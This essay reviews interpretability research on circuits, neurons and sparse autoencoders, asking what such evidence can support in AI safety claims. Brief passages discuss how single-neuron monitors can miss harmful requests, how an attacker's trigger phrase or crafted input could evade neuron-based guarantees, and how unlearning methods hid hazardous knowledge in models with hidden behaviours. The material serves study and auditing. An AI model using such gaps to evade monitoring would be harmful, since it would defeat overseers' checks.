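The faithfulness percentage also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit is 100% faithful. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher figure.

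Some of these disagreements come from testing different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so the connection appears irrelevant when its value is replaced with the value from another input. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection appear essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

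Which components count as the circuit for a task depends on the ablation method, and these methods differ a lot. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third study found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results incomparable.

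For a safety claim, the worst prompts matter more than the average one. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for them. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, which gave a million pairs, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's and the model's predictions (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with 0 for identical ones). For the indirect object circuit it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. A plausible explanation is that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. (Their test was harsher than the original, because the replacement sentence could differ in its object and place as well as its names.)

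A second circuit in GPT-2 small was much more reliable. It completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and even in the ten worst pairs its top answer was the same as the model's.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, a researcher can be 95% confident of an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence. The bound covers 99% of cases from the same distribution. The other 1% could be arbitrarily bad, so this supports a probabilistic claim about the circuit but not a universal one.

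### Networks that compensate for damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by disabling random parts of the network at each step.

*The Hydra Effect* refutes this guess, because it reports similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one layer at a time. They distinguish two effects. The direct effect is how much the output would change if every other part kept its original value. The total effect is how much the output changes when later parts are free to respond:

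$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect of later parts' responses}.$$

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage to one part should upset the parts that depend on it. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer's direct contribution is 4 points, ablating it might therefore lower the score by only 1.2.

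A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant. The part may contribute most of the effect in the intact network, with other parts compensating when it is ablated. Choosing better ablation values is hard to use as a fix, because this compensation is a real property of the network. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring direct effects, as path patching does, but then they miss any effect the part has through other parts.

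Self-repair also makes it harder to remove a dangerous ability by disabling the circuit behind it. A developer may have correctly shown that the circuit produces the behaviour, yet find after disabling it that other parts of the model now produce the behaviour instead. The developer would therefore have to test the altered model again. McGrath and colleagues do not know why self-repair exists when models never lose a layer in ordinary use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that can compensate.

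### Testing a whole explanation

Faithfulness tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't test the explanation of what each part does. Wang and colleagues' circuit would still have scored 87% if the labels "duplicate token heads" and "name mover heads" had been swapped in their table.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the labels too. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, and the method swaps them.

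Suppose a network reads three numbers, and a researcher claims that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part C is irrelevant. A's activation should mean "yes" on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping one activation for the other should make no difference. C's activation can be replaced with one from any input. The method makes every swap that the explanation permits in a single run, working back through the network from output to input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

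Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, using an explanation Redwood had already worked out by less formal means. A version that gave details for some of the heads recovered 88% of the model's performance, and one that gave details for all of them recovered 72%. More specific explanations allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

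A second test concerned induction, where a model continues a repeated pattern (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"). The standard account of the heads responsible recovered only 35% of the performance, although many researchers thought they understood these heads. Several amendments, which let information flow along more paths, raised the figure to 86%.

A low score is more informative than a high one because it shows that the explanation has left out or mislabelled something that matters on these inputs. A high score can mislead in at least two ways. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot distinguish which one a part detects. An explanation that omits parts that inhibit a behaviour, such as the negative name movers, may also seem to account for all of the behaviour when it does not.

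Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both *Causal Scrubbing* and the indirect object study, later reviewed the work and described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He called the results for the indirect object circuit "mediocre" and said that they led the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. According to a reply to his review, explanations of some toy models, such as networks that do modular arithmetic, hold up quite well under causal scrubbing.

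In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests to compare published circuits with an ideal circuit and with random ones. They set three strict tests for an ideal circuit. First, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time. Second, after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's. Third, the circuit should have no unnecessary connections.

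Two circuits from compiled programs, where the right answer is known, passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a toy transformer did best of the discovered circuits and passed two. The indirect object circuit and the circuit for years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit and 50% from the circuit for years with little loss of faithfulness.

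The indirect object circuit did better in the comparison with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its score was not due to chance. Wang and colleagues had clearly found part of what the model uses for the task, but they had missed other parts and included some that were unnecessary.

### Attribution graphs

The studies so far took a great deal of human effort for each behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published a largely automatic method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

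The method starts by building a second model that is easier to read. Because many neurons are polysemantic, Anthropic trained a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of a large number of learned features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

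$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ determines what they write at layer $\ell$.

In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. They fix the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and some scaling factors at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, at every layer and position to supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

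With the attention patterns fixed, each feature affects later features additively, so the effect of one on another can be calculated directly. The graph shows the strongest of these effects. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

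That swap is good evidence that the Texas features play the role the explanation gives them, as well as that they matter. If they merely mattered, disturbing them could have produced any wrong answer, but the swap produced the particular answer that the explanation predicted.

The corrected model matches the original exactly because the error terms guarantee it, so the match is not evidence that the features capture the model's computation. If the features captured nothing, the error terms would supply the whole MLP output and the match would still be exact. Error terms also have no incoming connections in the graph, so the explanation stops wherever a path traced backward reaches one.

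Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph then cannot show why a head attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit this would omit the most interesting step, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. (Anthropic researchers later in 2025 published an extension that traces attention back to features too.)

Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That success rate is impressive for a commercial model, and it may be enough to investigate a particular strange answer. It is far too low to support a claim about all prompts, and the unexplained prompts may well differ from the explained ones.

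### Neuron circuits and a common benchmark

Anthropic's method assumes that individual neurons mix too many concepts to serve as the units of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, questioned this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025). They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to an answer, and kept those that contributed most. For subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet"), a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb.

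When the exercise was repeated with cities, states and capitals, small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those groups changed the model's answer accordingly. Since the neurons are part of the original model, the circuit needs no replacement model or error terms. But it has the other limits of patching, and a neuron that plays a clear role on prompts about capitals may do something quite different on other prompts.

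*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by testing them on the same tasks, including identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, across several language models. It has two tracks, one for importance and one for role. In the first, a method must find the parts of a model that matter for a task. The benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the model to all of it, and combines the results into two scores. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits whose faithfulness stays close to 100%, so 200% counts as a failure.

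The second track tests how well methods find where the model stores a particular variable of a proposed algorithm, using interchange interventions to check their answers. Methods that learn from labelled examples of the variable did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

MIB makes it harder to get a good result by choosing a convenient test, and it gives some reason to trust one method over another. But it ranks methods by their average performance on known tasks, so the best method could still miss a mechanism that operates on rare prompts or one that none of the tasks cover.

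### Models trained to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are messy partly because almost every part connects to almost every other. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get cleaner circuits by training small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

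Researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well on each of a set of simple tasks when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One of them, small enough for a person to follow every connection, determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

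Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long enough text would dilute the signal and make the model get the depth wrong, and they were right. As with the repeated "Mary", knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict a failure before anyone had observed it, and here the researchers could read the reason from the weights.

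This is probably the strongest evidence that a circuit can be both small and understandable down to individual weights. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and OpenAI built them specifically to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to the sparse model would carry over. Until something like that works at scale, a safety claim about a deployed system needs evidence from that system, because a circuit in a sparse model is evidence only about the sparse model.

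## Superposition and whether single neurons can be read

A safety claim based on single neurons requires knowing what each neuron represents. The classic evidence against being able to know this is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars. You can't tell from its activation alone which of the two is in the picture.

Polysemanticity is an observation about which inputs make a neuron fire. Superposition is one explanation for it, and the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others. First, a network could store its features along orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, "cat" raises both, and "car" raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons are then polysemantic, although two features fit in two dimensions. A researcher could solve this problem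 by rotating the axes, but no rotation can undo superposition, because there are more features than axes. Second, a network could represent a feature as something other than a direction. Third, it could represent things by combining parts, with no separate feature for the whole.

### How a network can hold more features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. If $u$ and $v$ are random vectors of length 1, we can choose the axes so that $v$ points along the first one. Their overlap, $u \cdot v$, is then the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of $u$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$, so the size of the overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

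Now suppose that a feature with direction $v_j$ is active at strength 1, along with $k$ other features at the same strength. The activation vector $x$ is the sum of all their directions, and projecting it onto $v_j$ gives

$$x \cdot v_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i \cdot v_j .$$

The 1 is the signal and the sum is interference from the other features. If the directions are random, the terms of the sum have random signs and partly cancel. Each has a variance of $1/d$, so the sum has a variance of $k/d$ and a typical size of

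$$\sqrt{k/d} = \sqrt{64/4096} = 0.125$$

when 64 other features are active in 4,096 dimensions. If the feature itself is inactive, the 1 disappears and only the interference remains.

A network can cope with this because its neurons' nonlinearity lets it ignore anything below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 lies four standard deviations above the interference, so an inactive feature would cross it about one time in 30,000. In a network with a million features, about 30 inactive ones would appear active at any moment. But if 1,024 features were active at once, the interference would grow to 0.5, and the threshold would be nearly useless. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks trained on sparse features use superposition.

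The gain in capacity can be large. A standard bound on random vectors shows that 4,096 dimensions have room for $e^{16}$ directions, or nearly nine million, with no two overlapping by more than 0.125.

### A safety claim that rests on one neuron

Suppose a developer finds a neuron that fires on requests about dangerous pathogens, and claims that when the neuron is quiet, the model is not processing such a request. If the layer has 4,096 neurons and stores its features in random directions, the pathogen feature changes this neuron's activation by about 1/64. Sixty-four other active features together change it by about 1/8, which is eight times as much. In general, with $k$ other active features, the interference in one neuron is larger than the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so a quiet neuron is almost no evidence that the feature is absent. Someone who knew the feature's direction could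 read the feature from the same activations, with a signal of 1 against interference of about 1/8.

Ablation would not help the developer either. Setting the neuron to zero removes about 1/4,096 of the feature's squared length and disturbs many other features by a similar amount. The experiment would correctly show that the neuron hardly matters for pathogens, but it would leave the model's knowledge of them almost intact.

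Random directions are an unfavourable case for reading single neurons. Training could produce features that depend mainly on one or a few neurons, and a single neuron's activation would then be much better evidence of a feature. How much this happens in real networks is an empirical question, and researchers gave very different answers in 2023 and 2026.

### The evidence up to 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. To measure this problem at scale, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They scored each explanation by having a model guess the neuron's activations from the explanation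 alone, then comparing the guesses with the real activations.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), reports that the team found about 1.7% of neurons, or roughly 5,200, interpretable even by its most generous measure. He also recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

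The explainer may have caused some of the failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, and that more capable explaining models scored higher. Training the explained model with a different activation function (the $\sigma$ in the MLP formula) also raised scores, which suggests that polysemanticity depends partly on design choices.

Even a good score would not have shown that a neuron affects the model's behaviour in the way its explanation suggests. A neuron can activate at every mention of Canada while the model uses other components to recall facts about Canada. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which Chris Potts of Stanford University co-wrote, tested OpenAI's explanations for both properties. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no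 others. The second used interventions to check whether the model's behaviour with respect to that concept depends on the neuron. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had many errors in the first test, and their neurons had little or no causal effect in the second.

Image networks gave similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. By then much of the field had turned from neurons to learned features, mostly from sparse autoencoders.

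### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata helped discover the original examples in InceptionV1 and started OpenAI's project on explaining neurons. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he published a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are easy to read.

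Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and in the retrained version 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were at work, one would expect each neuron in the smaller networks to respond to more unrelated things instead.

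Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. In another famous circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in a spare direction for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

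For language models he gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. It counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately, as "poles". In many current models a neuron's activation is the product of two factors,

$$a = \sigma(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors. The first factor acts mainly as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the stream either way along its output direction. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2–4%.

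These figures depend on what counts as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to offshoots that neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop can see how these patterns are connected, but someone who sees only the finished model has a neuron that fires on two quite different patterns. Cammarata says that the percentage varies with how you treat weak activations and with "what you view as 'one thing'", and that nobody should rely on it too heavily.

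### Tests on current language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper to the essay, reports controlled measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced the circuits each neuron takes part in and grouped its uses into "modes", based on which other parts drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

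Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's activation token by token, where the neuron fires strongly. The experimenters removed the real activations, which made the model worse, and then put the predicted ones in their place. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to restore.
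- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The substitution test is the most relevant to safety because it measures a causal effect, which the 2023 explanations mostly failed to show. Its result is a considerable improvement on them, but it leaves 27% of the restorable damage unexplained and covers only each neuron's strong activations.

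*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports using the neuron as a unit of analysis. It found that many features of transcoders, the kind of MLP replacement used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, closely match a single neuron in what they read, what they write and when they are active. The remaining features represent many additional concepts that people can understand, but they vary between training runs with different random seeds.

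### What neurons write

Most earlier studies described a neuron by what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead uses a tool called the J-lens to examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in passages about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it raises the score for "John", which connects two topics that otherwise look unrelated. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

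Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to that fact.

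This makes neurons look much more orderly, but the "John" neuron would still be a poor alarm, because it may fire when the user is cracking passwords or when the user is studying the Bible. A monitor has to infer something about the input from the neuron's firing, and a single clear output does not make that inference less ambiguous. The clear output is more useful for predicting what the model will *do* with the signal.

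### Neurons without superposition, in a stream that has it

Superposition may still occur in transformers despite these findings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

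Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She adds that error correction is probably not worth the resources it would take. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so 112 neurons write to the stream per dimension. Their outputs have to overlap, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Finally, she cites a result from Goodfire, in which splitting a model's weights into subcomponents gave fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons.

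The network's structure supports the same conclusion. In a simplified transformer without the rescaling steps between layers, rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the computation unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. But an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. This gives some reason to expect training to align features with individual neurons.

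Arora and colleagues think this explains a mistake in previous comparisons. Researchers had often compared learned features with the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, after the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement.

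Even if every unit had a clear meaning, superposition in the stream would matter to someone trying to read a whole model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their main point does not depend on this. Because the units communicate through a stream with too few dimensions, the weights imply connections between unrelated units. Some of these connections are large, although the two units are never active together on ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens. A person reading the weights could mistake such a connection for a working mechanism, but dismissing them all would be just as unwise, because an unusual input might activate both units.

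### The critics

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic breakthrough. Others were unimpressed, and *Media Monitor* reports several of their responses, collected by MIT Technology Review. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far.

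Potts's complaint was fairer in October, before the November studies quantified much of what had been a hunch. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose main job someone can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone understands. The two figures are compatible because a person can know what each neuron mainly does without understanding what the neurons compute together. Hilton's quantity is closer to what matters for safety claims, though there is no agreed way to measure it.

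*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which agrees with Goodfire's picture. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary (non-mixture-of-experts) models tested, with increases ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to roughly sixfold in Qwen3 and more than twentyfold in Gemma 3.

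inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left one part of the model alone, an expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, and not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. The group has not checked whether this applies to Goodfire's model.

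testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but asks how well its descriptions hold up on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Ordinary documents are the easiest case for any of these methods, and safety claims are mostly about the other kinds of text. The author also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt would.

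### What readable neurons would settle

If Goodfire is right that nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, auditors could quickly find candidate mechanisms and test them by intervention. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested some of these uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen this way also steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

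Shone and Dunlap also looked at models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Here, evidence from neurons overturned a safety claim that testing outputs might have supported. Establishing such a claim is harder, and the first difficulty is the activations that Goodfire's test removed.

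**Weak activations.** An average rise of 2.9% in loss could come from a small share of tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the average loss starts at 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. One token in a hundred could account for all of it if the loss on each of those tokens rose by 5.8, which would make the model about 330 times less likely to produce the right token there. If a refusal depended on weak activations, losing that refusal would barely change the average loss on ordinary text.

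Descriptions of neurons are also least reliable when the neurons fire weakly. Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. Similarly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that weights were harder to explain when removing them had a small effect. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests its descriptions beyond each neuron's peak behaviour, but only on the 500 inputs that activate the neuron most.

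Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare, harmless second mode for tornadoes. Other rare roles could be harder to find. A role that comes up once in a billion tokens would appear about ten times in a corpus of 10 billion, and an attacker's trigger phrase might not appear at all.

The 95% figure for predicting when a neuron fires also looks weaker for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and about 5,000 in which it doesn't. The description would still be a useful summary, but someone using it to search for dangerous inputs would mostly find false alarms.

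A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs and 490 billion groups of three. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that models represent many concepts by adding together the contributions of groups of neurons, and that the same neurons serve several concepts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups behind recurring behaviours, and cites earlier work in which small sets of neurons do arithmetic, for example by detecting what range a number falls in. Someone could describe each range detector correctly and still not know which sums the model gets wrong. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question, and it may be the biggest one for safety. A useful model should have neurons for chemical synthesis, numbered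 instructions and fictional settings, but together they might contribute to harmful output.

Even a complete and tested set of neuron descriptions would not by itself guarantee a limit on a model's behaviour. Suppose 10,000 neurons contribute to a score that decides whether the model refuses, and each description gets its neuron's contribution wrong by about 0.1. The total error is around 10 if the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel, but 1,000 if they all have the same sign. Tests on ordinary text would tend to show a total near 10. Anyone making a claim about all inputs has to allow for 1,000 unless they can prove that no input makes the errors add up this way, and an attacker will be looking for such an input.

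## Learned features as a substitute for neurons

In 2023 many researchers gave up on single neurons and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to look for units with one meaning each. If a model stores its features in superposition, an SAE might recover them and could produce the complete list of features that *Toy Models of Superposition* described as a goal.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

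An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, often from the residual stream, and rewrites it in two steps. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

In the basic version, $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Researchers call each entry of $f(x)$ a latent, because the SAE learned it and it may not match any feature the model uses. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the few directions whose latents are active. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

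Training on a large body of text adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's relative weight. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find. A person or a language model then interprets each latent, usually from the texts that activate it.

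The penalty on activity distorts the activations. If one latent, with a direction of length 1, must reconstruct a component of strength $a$, the SAE's loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every activation is therefore too small, and a component weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

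Rare features are at a disadvantage under either version. A feature of strength $a$ that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens adds at most about $p\,a^2$ to the average error if the dictionary omits it. Omitting a feature that occurs once in a million tokens therefore adds 10,000 times less error than omitting an equally strong one that occurs once in a hundred.

### Are the latents the true units?

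Anthropic had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) specified in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such a set of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature splits into simpler ones.

To test completeness, they compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the closest direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). For 657 latents, or 43%, the closest match scored below 0.7. (An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the same count but a share of 35%.) They then added the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. All but 29 of the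 657 improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. One of them fires on "make sure", while the nearest latents in the smaller SAE were for words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect".

Most of the other latents were versions of something the smaller SAE already had. For example, a single latent for weekdays in the smallest dictionary splits into latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152 latents.

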